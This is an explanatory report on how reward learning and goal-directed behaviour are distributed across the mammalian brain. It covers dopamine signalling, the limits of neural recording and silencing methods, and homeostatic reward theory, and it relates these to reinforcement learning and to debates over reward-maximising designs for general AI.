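# Reward learning and goal-directed behaviour across the brain, and what they imply for the design of artificial general intelligence

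## The question and the concepts it needs

In reward learning, an animal comes to repeat actions that brought it food, water or relief. Goal-directed behaviour is a narrower concept, in which the animal acts because it knows what the action brings about and wants that result now. Most of the evidence on both comes from mice, rats and monkeys, in which experimenters can record single neurons and switch groups of them off. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn what to do from a numerical score.

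In a typical experiment, a thirsty mouse faces a screen with its front paws on a small wheel. A striped patch appears on the left or right, and the mouse must turn the wheel to move the patch to the middle. A correct turn earns a drop of water, while a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a two-second wait. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, trained 139 mice on this task, which learned to choose correctly on about 81% of trials.

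When the drop of water arrives, we can ask which parts of the brain register it, which learn from it so that the mouse does better later, and which decide how the mouse turns the wheel when the next patch appears. One small circuit might do all of this, or most of the brain might take part in each step. Meshulam and colleagues could tell from the activity of nearly every region they recorded whether the mouse had just received water, although the licking that follows a drop may explain much of the difference in activity. Their result is evidence about where the brain registers reward, but it doesn't show where the brain learns from it.

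### The parts of the brain

| Region | Where it lies | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Midbrain dopamine neurons | The ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, neighbouring cell groups on the floor of the midbrain | Release dopamine, a chemical messenger best known for marking reward as better or worse than expected |
| Striatum | Deep in each hemisphere; the input stage of a group of structures called the basal ganglia | Helps to select actions, and receives more dopamine fibres than any other region |
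| Frontal cortex | The front of the brain's folded outer sheet | Planning, keeping track of a task, weighing outcomes |
| Sensory cortex | Mostly the back and sides of the same sheet | Analyses sights, sounds and touch |
| Amygdala | A cluster of cell groups beneath the cortex | Marks events as good or bad |
| Hippocampus | A curved structure beneath the cortex | Memory for places and events |
| Hypothalamus | The base of the brain | Tracks bodily needs such as thirst and hunger |
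| Brainstem | The stalk between brain and spinal cord, with the midbrain at its top | Reflexes and basic movements, including licking and swallowing |
| Cerebellum | Behind the brainstem | Corrects movements from their errors |

*Diversity matters*, a review of dopamine neurons, puts their number in the midbrain at only 20,000 to 30,000 in rodents and 400,000 to 600,000 in humans. But each one branches extensively. According to *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed*, the output fibre of a single dopamine neuron in a rat's substantia nigra forms between 102,000 and 245,000 synapses (contacts with other neurons) in the striatum. Together, the substantia nigra's roughly 12,000 dopamine neurons form between one and three billion synapses there. Neurons that branch this widely seem better suited to sending one message to many receivers than to sending each receiver a different one.

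The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, is the part of the frontal cortex that will matter most in this report. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes how some neurons there respond to an odour according to the juice it predicts, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. Their activity therefore depends on how much the animal values the juice at that moment, as well as on the smell.

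No single region in the table holds the animal's goals. In *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014) assign needs to the hypothalamus, good and bad to the amygdala, the representation of the world and the task to the cortex and hippocampus, and selection to the basal ganglia. On their account, a goal arises from the interaction of all these regions. They derived this division by mapping a theoretical control architecture, which they also use in robots, onto the rodent brain. It is a proposal about how the parts fit together, and it needs support from experiments on each part.

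### Reward, policy, return and value

Reinforcement learning describes an agent (the learner) that takes a series of actions in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, which training teaches it to obtain more of. In an animal, food, water or relief supplies the reward to the learning circuits. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation.

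The return is the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If a drop of water has a reward of 1 and comes at the third step, and γ is 0.9, the return is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a more general definition, in which the discount can differ from one step to the next, so the same mathematics covers tasks that end and begin again. Under this definition, one policy ranks at least as high as another if, from some point on, its expected running total never falls below the other's.

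An agent cannot know the return in advance, because its environment and its own choices are partly unpredictable. It can, however, learn a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come from a situation or an action. If the mouse in the example expects to earn its drop four times in five, the value of its situation is 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65.

*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of values. To choose, an agent compares the values of its options and tends to take the best. To learn, it compares the value it expected with the reward it received, and corrects its estimate. The difference between the expected value and the reward is the reward prediction error, and temporal-difference learning is an algorithm that makes this correction from one moment to the next, before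 the final outcome is known. Many systems that learn this way have an "actor", which holds the policy, and a "critic", which holds the values. In *What Is Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Agüera y Arcas describes how each improves the other. The critic learns from the rewards that the actor's moves produce, and the actor uses the critic's estimates to decide which moves to favour. Both can start from random guesses, as long as random moves sometimes earn a reward.

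### Reward functions and utility functions

A reward function is the rule that turns events into reward. In a computer program, a person writes this rule "to encourage the agent to exhibit some desired behavior", as the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it. In an animal, evolution built the circuits that turn events into reward. In both cases the reward function trains the agent, but it need not describe what the agent wants after training.

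A utility function describes what an agent wants by giving every outcome a number, such that the agent's choices maximise the expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit such a function exactly when they obey four axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. A small enough change in a gamble's probabilities must not reverse a preference. Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, must not change which one the agent prefers. An agent that obeys the axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility, even if nothing inside it computes utilities.

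A standard experiment separates the two notions. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food repellent by pairing it with nausea. When the rat is returned to the lever, it may keep pressing out of habit, or it may hold back, which indicates goal-directed action. The same reward function can have trained either rat, but only the one that holds back is choosing by what the food is worth to it now, as a utility maximiser would.

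They also differ mathematically. The reward hypothesis, a founding assumption of reinforcement learning, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) sets out when this is true. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action can capture an agent's preferences if, and only if, they obey the four axioms and a fifth, which governs how preferences respond to delay. An agent can therefore have a utility function that no reward of this kind reproduces. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that such an agent may need a second signal, which multiplies the rewards, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks this kind of reward cannot express.

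Conversely, some reward function will fit almost any regular behaviour, including behaviour that does the animal no good. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out that any fixed rule assigning one action to each situation is the best policy if the reward is +1 for the action the rule prescribes and −1 for every other. The claim that a brain maximises reward is therefore informative only if researchers identify the reward independently of the behaviour, for example by finding how water affects the neurons of a thirsty animal.

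The answer matters to designers of general AI because the brain is the one general intelligence that evolution is known to have produced, and both advocates and critics of reward-maximising designs appeal to it. Advocates, including proponents of the "reward is enough" hypothesis, can point to dopamine neurons whose firing resembles the error term in temporal-difference learning. Critics can reply that several brain systems jointly produce a goal. Verschure and colleagues argue from the rodent brain that goals are not single scalar functions that the animal's behaviour optimises. Agüera y Arcas finds the match with dopamine illuminating but warns that temporal-difference learning "can't be the whole story", since people learn board games that defeat the algorithm. If one reward signal trained nearly the whole brain, a machine built that way would have a precedent, but if reward trains only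 a few circuits and the rest learn by other means, the brain is a precedent for combining several kinds of learning.

### Broad or limited: four separate claims

The best-known limited view comes from the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, who proposed that three large brain structures each learn in a different way. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers on the cerebellum, describes this scheme, in which the basal ganglia learn from reward, the cerebellum learns from errors by comparing a movement with its target, and the cortex learns without a teaching signal, by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. The division is less sharp than this description implies. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences*, a review of how movements become automatic, mentions the suggestion that signals from the basal ganglia teach the cortex, in which case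 reward would shape the cortex indirectly.

In a thought experiment about simple brains, Agüera y Arcas supposes that dopamine began as a signal that food was nearby. Any neuron whose firing affects later dopamine would then benefit from adjusting its connections so that it fires when doing so leads to more dopamine. Every such neuron would be a small reinforcement learner. He adds that vertebrates came to use dopamine in a more complex way.

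Evidence for one view often leaves the other standing, because "reward operates in this region" can mean any of four things:

1. A reward signal is present. The region's activity differs according to whether reward came, or how much reward the animal expects.
2. Dopamine delivers the signal there.
3. The signal changes synapses there, so that the region itself learns from reward.
4. The behaviour needs the region. If an experimenter silences it, the animal learns or chooses worse.

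Presence is the easiest to establish, and it implies none of the rest. In recordings from six visual areas of the mouse cortex, Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, found that 11,032 of 54,039 units, about a fifth, changed their activity specifically around reward. (A unit is a set of electrical spikes that appears to come from one neuron.) Most of those units fired less. *Hierarchical Distribution of Reward Representation in the Cortical and Hippocampal Regions* reports that, of six regions in rats, the hippocampus predicted reward most accurately and the motor cortices least. Neither result shows how the information got there. Dopamine is one candidate, and acetylcholine is another. Souza and colleagues cite earlier work in which neurons of the primary visual cortex came to signal the delay before a reward, and this learning depended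 on fibres that release acetylcholine. The striatum is the usual candidate for changes at synapses, and *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* describes it as the place where reward-gated change is thought to occur.

A region can pass the test of presence but fail the test of need. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) used a wheel-for-water task much like the one above, except that the mouse could also earn water by holding still when no patch appeared. Activity rose across the whole upper surface of the cortex before the mouse moved. The activity of 15% of neurons in the primary motor cortex, and 20% in the cortex that handles touch, predicted an upcoming movement. The team then silenced 52 sites on the surface, one at a time, with a laser that excited inhibitory neurons from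 the moment the patches appeared until the mouse responded. Choices shifted away from the patch on the side opposite the silenced site only when the laser hit the visual cortex or the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. Silencing the primary motor cortex or the touch cortex, where the signal of upcoming movement was strongest, had only minor effects, even on whether the mouse moved.

That signal concerned movement, so the result does not settle whether behaviour depends on reward signals. The laser was also on only at the moment of choice, so the silenced sites might still contribute to learning. Other regions might also have compensated for them. But it is easy to draw the inference that failed here, that behaviour depends on activity because the activity is present, from a map of reward signals too.

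Animals can use value to choose between options or to learn about them. Miller and colleagues built a task for rats that separates these two uses. The rat first chose one of two ports. Each choice usually opened the same one of two further ports, but sometimes opened the other. The second port then gave water with a probability of 80% or 20%, and these probabilities switched without warning. The rat therefore chose between the first ports but learned about the second ones. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the values of the second ports, and only weakly tracked those of the first. When the team silenced the region, the rats' behaviour changed in the way a computer model predicted if learning was disrupted. Disrupting choice in the model did not reproduce the change.

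Other experiments on the same region gave conflicting results about choice. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced its middle part in rats choosing between different goods, and their choices did not change. The team had earlier found the same for the outer part. The silencing worked, since it disrupted the same rats on another task known to depend on the middle part. In mice, however, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that silencing the outer part impaired such choices. Those mice chose by smell, and the experiment could not rule out that the silencing had disturbed their processing of odours.

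## What each experimental method can and cannot show

Each of the four claims requires its own kind of evidence. Electrode recordings can show that a region's activity changes with reward. Researchers must measure dopamine to show that it carries the signal there, and must switch the region off to show that behaviour depends on it. Each method also has its own errors, some of which can produce a false reward signal.

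### Recording spikes

Neurons communicate by firing spikes, voltage pulses that last about a millisecond, and an electrode close to a neuron can detect each one. Early electrodes typically recorded one neuron at a time. A Neuropixels probe is a silicon needle 70 micrometres wide and a centimetre long, with 960 recording sites, of which 384 can be active at once. It samples each active site 30,000 times a second and covers about 4 mm of tissue at its densest setting (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018, *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*). In a mouse, one probe can therefore record from the motor cortex and the striatum together. A newer version has 1,536 active sites. Using two of these in each mouse, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues recorded an average of 1,139 units per session (2026, *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals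 brain-wide communication*).

Each recording site picks up spikes from several neurons, so software has to sort the spikes by their shape and by which sites record them. It may merge two neurons into one or miss some of a neuron's spikes, and these errors can become more or less frequent as the brain moves relative to the probe. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* kept only 75,708 of its 621,733 units, about 12%, as well-isolated neurons. The probes also miss some cells altogether. *Neuropixels reveal laminar microcircuit organization in monkey V1 in vivo* warns that sites 20 micrometres apart may miss very small neurons.

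Spikes alone do not show which chemical a neuron releases. To identify dopamine neurons, researchers can give them a gene for a light-sensitive protein and look for recorded neurons that fire within milliseconds of a flash. *Neuropixels Opto* describes a probe with built-in light emitters for this purpose. Even the spikes of an identified dopamine neuron do not show how much dopamine reaches the regions it connects to. Spike recordings therefore support little more than the claim that a reward signal is present.

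### Measuring dopamine

In fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, an experimenter places a thin carbon electrode in the tissue and sweeps its voltage up and down ten or more times a second. Dopamine at the electrode's surface loses electrons during the sweep, producing a measurable current. Salinas, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct sub-second dopamine signaling in dorsolateral striatum*, explain the method's limits. It compares each reading with a recent baseline, so it gives no absolute concentration and measures slow changes poorly. It also cannot distinguish dopamine from noradrenaline, a close chemical relative. An older method, microdialysis, identifies the chemical precisely by drawing off fluid, but each sample takes 5 to 20 minutes.

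Fibre photometry measures dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. A virus makes cells in the target region produce a modified dopamine receptor joined to a fluorescent protein, which glows more brightly when dopamine binds. An optic fibre carries light in and collects the glow. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* gives the reported speeds of two sensors. The dLight1.1 signal takes 9.5 milliseconds to rise to half its peak and 90 to fall by half, while the DA2m signal takes about 50 and 360. If two pulses of dopamine come 200 milliseconds apart, about a fifth of the first dLight1.1 signal remains when the second pulse arrives, compared with about two-thirds for DA2m.

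The optical fibre collects the combined light from all the sensor-bearing cells near its tip. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) therefore treat their recordings as the total signal in a region, which cannot show what individual dopamine fibres convey.

Voltammetry and photometry sometimes give different results. Salinas and colleagues used both at once on slices of mouse striatum and added cocaine, which blocks the transporter that clears dopamine. Both methods showed longer dopamine pulses, but only voltammetry showed higher peaks. The team suggested that dopamine was spreading further before it was cleared, so the electrode detected it from a larger volume even though the neurons released no more. When they repeated the test with a more specific blocker and a less sensitive electrode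 setting, the increase in peak height disappeared, which supported their explanation.

Roshgadol, Chouinard and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitive dLight3 for imaging broad-spectrum dopamine events across brain regions*, traced the disagreement to the sensors. They built dLight3.8, whose brightness can change about five times as much as its parent sensor's. When they blocked the transporter with another drug, dLight3.8 registered higher peaks, as voltammetry did, but the parent sensor did not reproduce the voltammetry curve. The older sensors' limited range therefore probably caused at least part of the disagreement, and an unchanged peak on one of them is weak evidence that dopamine did not rise.

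Brightness can also change for reasons unrelated to dopamine. *Obtaining artifact-corrected signals in fiber photometry* lists electrical noise, movement, and bleaching, in which the sensor fades under the light. Many laboratories therefore also light the sensor at a wavelength where dopamine should not alter its brightness. *Fluorescence detection of dopamine signaling to the primate striatum* (Yan, Amita and colleagues, 2025) used this control in monkeys. In one part of the striatum, the signal under 465-nanometre light changed with the outcome of a trial while the 405-nanometre control did not, which is evidence against a movement artefact. But the control wavelength has to suit the sensor. *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons* reports that with the sensor GRAB-DA3m, a drug that raises dopamine lowered the brightness at 405 nanometres slightly, so subtracting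 that control would exaggerate the dopamine signal.

Dopamine sensors can also bind noradrenaline, as *Multimodal detection of dopamine by sniffer cells expressing genetically encoded fluorescent sensors* notes. Bouchard and colleagues silenced noradrenaline neurons while recording from the frontal cortex of mice. The response to water shrank only a little, so most of it was probably dopamine. The slow fading of the signal is a harder problem in the cortex. In brain slices, Roshgadol and colleagues found that it faded about ten times more slowly in the prefrontal cortex than in the dorsolateral striatum, perhaps because the cortex has fewer transporters. Recordings in the cortex might therefore miss a brief dip in dopamine, such as one that can follow a missing reward.

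With these precautions, photometry and voltammetry can show that dopamine delivers a reward signal to a region, but not what the signal does there.

### Imaging the human brain

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a human brain, so much of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons and peak about five seconds later. It divides the brain into cubes, typically two or three millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. In pattern decoding, an analyst trains a program to tell rewarded from unrewarded trials by the pattern of activity across many cubes. This can work even when a region's average activity is the same in both kinds of trial.

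fMRI covers the whole brain at once, but Chang and colleagues point out that it is too coarse to reveal how cells compute. A change in blood oxygen also does not identify the chemical behind it. A reward response in a region that receives dopamine is thus evidence that a signal is present, and it leaves open whether dopamine delivered it.

### Encoding and decoding

Encoding and decoding analyses both start from a record of the neural activity and events on each trial. An encoding analysis predicts the activity from the events. In the International Brain Laboratory's version, each event, such as the arrival of a water reward, adds a brief response of adjustable shape to a neuron's predicted firing. The analyst fits all the responses together, then removes one event and refits the rest. If removing the reward makes the prediction much worse, the neuron's activity has a statistical relation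 to reward that the other events in the model do not explain.

A decoding analysis predicts the event from the activity. To decode reward, the same team proceeded as follows:

1. Count each neuron's spikes in the 200 milliseconds after the water or the noise.
2. Set aside a fifth of the trials.
3. On the remaining trials, find a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum of the counts best separates rewarded from unrewarded trials.
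4. Use these weights to predict reward on the trials set aside.
5. Repeat until every fifth of the trials has served as the test.
6. Compare the score with the score expected if the activity had no relation to reward.

The mice earned water on about 81% of trials, so a decoder that always predicted reward would be right about 81% of the time without using any neural data. The team therefore averaged the accuracy on rewarded trials with the accuracy on unrewarded trials. A decoder that always predicts reward scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%.

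A high decoding score shows that an analyst with access to the spikes can work out whether reward came, but not that the brain does so. The decoder's weights exist in the analyst's computer, and there may be no neuron that combines the same inputs in the same way. Scores from different regions are also hard to compare, because Chang and colleagues found that decoding improved strongly with the number of units recorded. A region with 500 units can outscore a region with 50 even if each of its neurons carries less information. Researchers have to intervene to get evidence that the brain uses a signal, and the primary motor cortex results from Zatka-Haas and colleagues are a cautionary example of how an intervention can turn out.

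### When movement looks like reward

Animals move differently when they receive a reward, so a decoder can identify rewarded trials from a neuron that responds only to movement. For example, a neuron might fire 5 spikes per second plus one for each lick, with no other input. If a mouse licks 7 times a second on rewarded trials and once a second on unrewarded trials, the neuron averages 12 and 6 spikes per second, respectively. If the spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, a decoder that classifies a trial as rewarded when it counts nine or more spikes in one second is right on about 85% of trials, even though the neuron carries no information about reward beyond what the licking gives.

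An analyst can fix this by comparing trials with the same amount of licking. On trials with 4 licks per second, the neuron fires at 5 + 4 = 9 spikes per second whether or not water came, so the decoder performs at chance. If the neuron also fired 2 extra spikes per second for reward itself, its rate on the matched trials would still differ, at 11 with water and 9 without. When exact matches are scarce, the analyst can instead fit an equation with one term for licking and another for reward.

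Both remedies need some rewarded trials with little licking or some unrewarded trials with a lot of it. In the International Brain Laboratory's wheel task, mice drank by licking, and the team could not separate licking from reward. They propose stimulating dopamine neurons directly, so that the mouse has nothing to lick, or comparing the same licking movements before and after the mouse has drunk its fill. Yan and colleagues used a simpler check, aligning the dopamine signal with the start of each lick and eye movement, and found no relation to either.

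Matching trials on licking can also shrink a real value signal along with the artefact. If a mouse licks faster when it wants the water more, then it wants the water about equally on trials with equal licking.

### When slow drift looks like value

Recordings change gradually over a session as the probe shifts in the tissue and the animal tires, and learned values change gradually too. Two series that both drift will often correlate within a session even if neither affects the other. Standard significance tests don't allow for this because they treat each trial as an independent observation. If a neuron's firing rises slowly over 200 trials, neighbouring trials are so similar that the 200 may amount to only a handful of independent observations.

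Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, measured how often the standard test for action-value neurons gives false positives. They simulated an animal choosing between two actions whose chances of reward changed from block to block, and 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The test classified 42% of these neurons as encoding the value of one action, where slightly under 10% would be expected by chance. It also classified 42% of neurons that did encode the value of an action as doing so.

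The paper also identifies a problem that does not depend on drift. A neuron may track only how likely the animal is to choose the left-hand action, which depends on the values of both actions. In noisy data, the test may detect the neuron's correlation with one value but miss its correlation with the other, and so mistake it for a value neuron. The paper then reanalyses recordings from the basal ganglia in which earlier work had reported value neurons, using a method that guards against drift, and detects none. The striatum may still encode these values, but the older correlations are poor evidence that it does.

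The International Brain Laboratory guarded against drift with pseudo-sessions. The team paired the recorded neural activity with false stimulus sequences, typically 200, generated by the same rules as the real task. The mouse never saw these sequences, so any success in decoding them must come from drift or chance. The decoding score for the real sequence counts as significant only if it beats nearly all the scores for the false ones. Rewards depend on the mouse's choices as well as on the stimuli, so for reward the team fitted a model of the mouse's behaviour and used it to simulate choices on the false sequences. The team had no adequate model of wheel movements, so it used movements from other sessions.

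Another control shifts the spikes in time relative to the behaviour. The team cut 20 samples from each end of the two series, which left 41 alignments, the true one and 20 shifts in each direction. Slow drift produces a similar correlation at all of them, while a precise link between spikes and movement produces the strongest correlation at the true one. For significance at the 5% level, the correlation at the true alignment had to be among the two strongest.

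### Switching regions off and on

A lesion, the oldest way to test whether a behaviour needs a brain region, destroys the tissue permanently. Drugs act temporarily. Muscimol, which mimics the brain's main inhibitory messenger, quiets the neurons around the injection for hours. Blocking dopamine receptors leaves the neurons active, so experimenters can test whether the behaviour depends on dopamine in that region. In chemogenetic silencing, a virus makes chosen neurons produce an engineered receptor, and a drug that acts on it quiets them for an hour or more. The drug may have effects of its own, so experimenters also need to give it to animals without the receptor.

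Optogenetics uses light-sensitive proteins to excite or inhibit chosen neurons within milliseconds, so an experimenter can test a region's role in learning separately from its role in choice. If silencing the region when the outcome arrives impairs later choices, the region contributes to learning. If silencing it while the animal decides changes that decision, the region contributes to choice. An experimenter can't separate these roles with a lesion or a slow-acting drug, because either one affects the region during both periods.

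A change in behaviour after a brain region is silenced does not prove that the region computes the animal's choice. Suppose region A sends steady background input to region B, which computes the choice. Silencing A disturbs B, so the animal chooses badly even though A carried no information about the options. Recording from B while A is silenced can reveal this disturbance.

An animal may normally use a brain region even if silencing or damaging that region leaves its behaviour unchanged. The International Brain Laboratory notes that silencing regions that earlier recordings linked to a task has sometimes had little effect on behaviour, which suggests that other regions also take part. The brain has more time to compensate after a lesion than during brief silencing. If brief silencing ruins a skill that animals with old lesions perform well, the brain may have relearned the skill after the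 damage, or the silencing may have disturbed another region that produces it.

Optogenetic stimulation tests whether a signal is sufficient. An experimenter can make dopamine neurons fire just after an action and see whether the animal repeats the action, or, as in the blocking experiment described later, supply dopamine when the animal would otherwise learn nothing new. Learning in either case shows that extra dopamine can cause it. But light can make many neurons fire together, at rates they seldom reach naturally. Bouchard and colleagues found that a single 10-millisecond flash on midbrain dopamine neurons produced a clear signal in the prefrontal cortex. This confirmed that their sensor worked there, but a drop of water given as a reward may activate fewer of these neurons, and less synchronously. To avoid overstimulating the neurons, experimenters can measure dopamine in the target region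 and dim the light until the response matches the response to a real reward.

None of these methods measures a synapse. To do that, researchers usually keep a thin slice of brain alive, stimulate the incoming fibres and record the receiving neuron's response before and after a pulse of dopamine. A lasting change shows that dopamine can alter those synapses, but not that it does so while an animal learns. To investigate that, researchers block dopamine receptors in the region during training and test the animal afterwards.

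| Method | Quantity measured | Resolution | Claim supported | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, including Neuropixels | Spikes of single neurons | Under a millisecond; single neurons | A reward signal is present | Movement or drift that mimics reward; mis-sorted spikes |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | Seconds; 2–3 mm | A reward signal is present | Mixes many neurons; chemical source unknown |
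| Fibre photometry | Brightness of a dopamine sensor | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds; tissue near the fibre tip | Dopamine delivers the signal | Limited range, slow decay, movement, noradrenaline |
| Fast-scan cyclic voltammetry | Current from dopamine at a carbon electrode | About 100 milliseconds; tissue around the electrode | Dopamine delivers the signal | Misses slow changes; confuses dopamine with noradrenaline |
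| Recording in brain slices | Strength of synapses before and after dopamine | Milliseconds; single neurons | Dopamine can change synapses | Conditions differ from those in a learning animal |
| Lesions | Behaviour after permanent damage | Days or longer; millimetres | Behaviour needs the region | Other regions compensate |
| Drugs | Behaviour under the drug | Minutes to hours; about a millimetre | Behaviour needs the region, or dopamine within it | The drug spreads |
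| Chemogenetic silencing | Behaviour while chosen neurons are quiet | About an hour or more; chosen cell types | Behaviour needs those neurons | The drug acts on other receptors |
| Optogenetic inhibition | Behaviour during brief silencing | Milliseconds to seconds; chosen cells near the light | Behaviour needs the neurons at that moment | Disturbs distant regions |
| Optogenetic stimulation | Behaviour after artificial firing | Milliseconds; chosen cells near the light | The signal is sufficient to teach or to prompt an action | Exceeds natural firing |

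## Where reward comes from: bodily needs, the hypothalamus and the brainstem

A drop of water is worth more to a thirsty mouse than to one that has just drunk. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reports that the drop causes a fast rise in dopamine in the nucleus accumbens (the lower part of the striatum) when the mouse is thirsty, and a much smaller rise when it is not. Since the drop is the same, the brain must combine the feel and taste of water with the state of the body. Researchers have traced part of the circuit that does this for thirst and hunger.

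### From thirst and hunger to dopamine

When a mouse loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated. A barrier separates most of the brain from the blood, but two small structures, the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis, lack it. Neurons there respond directly to the blood's concentration. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review, describes how stimulating one type of neuron in the subfornical organ with light makes mice drink at once. The stimulation also appears to be unpleasant, so thirsty mice may drink partly to relieve the discomfort. The subfornical organ connects to several parts of the hypothalamus, and stimulating one of these, the median preoptic nucleus, also makes mice seek water.

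Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, traced the signal to the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area. They imaged single neurons in thirsty mice that had five minutes to drink. While the mice licked, 22% of the dopamine neurons became active. About ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was gone and water was reaching the blood, 39% became active. Salty water, which dehydrates the body, produced the response during licking but not the delayed one. Water delivered directly into the stomach produced the delayed response without any drinking.

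The delayed signal passes through the lateral hypothalamus. Certain neurons there become active after water enters the body and inhibit a group of inhibitory neurons in the ventral tegmental area, which frees the dopamine neurons to fire. Silencing these hypothalamic neurons stopped infused water from activating the dopamine neurons. Stimulating the thirst neurons of the subfornical organ made sated mice drink voraciously, but their dopamine neurons hardly responded until water arrived, and then responded more strongly than usual. The thirst neurons therefore control how strongly dopamine neurons respond to water, but don't produce the reward signal by themselves.

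Hunger works in a similar way. Going without food activates AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus. In the preprint *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues trained mice to poke their noses into one port for food after one tone, and into another port for water after a second tone. Hungry mice completed 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. In thirsty mice, the figures were almost exactly reversed. When the team used a drug to activate the AgRP neurons of five well-fed mice, the mice completed 65% of food trials, up from 22%. Their dopamine neurons' average response to the food tone more than doubled, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly.

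Yet most of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones. If hunger made these neurons more excitable, it would have strengthened their response to the water tone too. So hunger probably acts on the food signal before it reaches them. The AgRP neurons do not connect directly to the ventral tegmental area, and the route between them is still unknown, although the shortest one probably runs through the lateral hypothalamus.

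The brainstem controls much of the movement involved in eating and drinking. During swallowing, for example, a brainstem circuit activates dozens of muscles in the right order and keeps food out of the airway. The brainstem also receives signals about the body's needs. When the body is short of sodium, the hormone aldosterone acts on neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a brainstem relay for taste, and in the amygdala.

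### Reward as a fall in drive

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. They describe the body by a list of variables, such as its water content, glucose level and temperature, each with a set point, the level at which the body works best. Drive measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

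D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point. n and m determine how steeply drive grows. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose water is the only need, n is 4 and m is 2, so drive is the square of the deficit. A drink that cuts the deficit from 4 to 3 has a reward of 16 − 9 = 7, and one that cuts it from 1 to 0 has a reward of only 1. Another unit would take the animal past its set point and have a reward of −1. If the animal also has a food deficit of 4, its drive starts at √(4⁴ + 4⁴), or about 22.6, and the drink from 4 to 3 lowers it to about 18.4, giving a reward of about 4.3 instead of 7. Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, and both above 1, partly so that one need reduces the reward for meeting another, since strong needs do suppress others. Hunger, for example,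 inhibits sexual behaviour.

They also prove that an agent which maximises this reward keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that later rewards count for less. With D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the return only by reducing later drives. If γ were 1, the intermediate drives would cancel, and an animal that nearly died of thirst before drinking would earn the same return as one that drank promptly.

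The theory lets researchers identify reward without inferring it from behaviour, because they can measure hydration or temperature directly. In practice it is less independent of behaviour, because they still have to estimate the set points and exponents.

The theory also explains results that Hull's version could not. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell less each day, and when the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance, although this moved them away from the set point at first. Under the theory, warming up early is rewarding overall because it prevents a larger deviation later.

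Timing is a harder problem, because dopamine neurons respond to water within moments, long before it reaches the blood. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the coming fall in drive from taste and smell. Saccharin would then be rewarding because its sweetness leads the brain to expect calories that never arrive. In support, they cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Those given the water by mouth quickly learned to peck, while those given it through a tube into the stomach did not.

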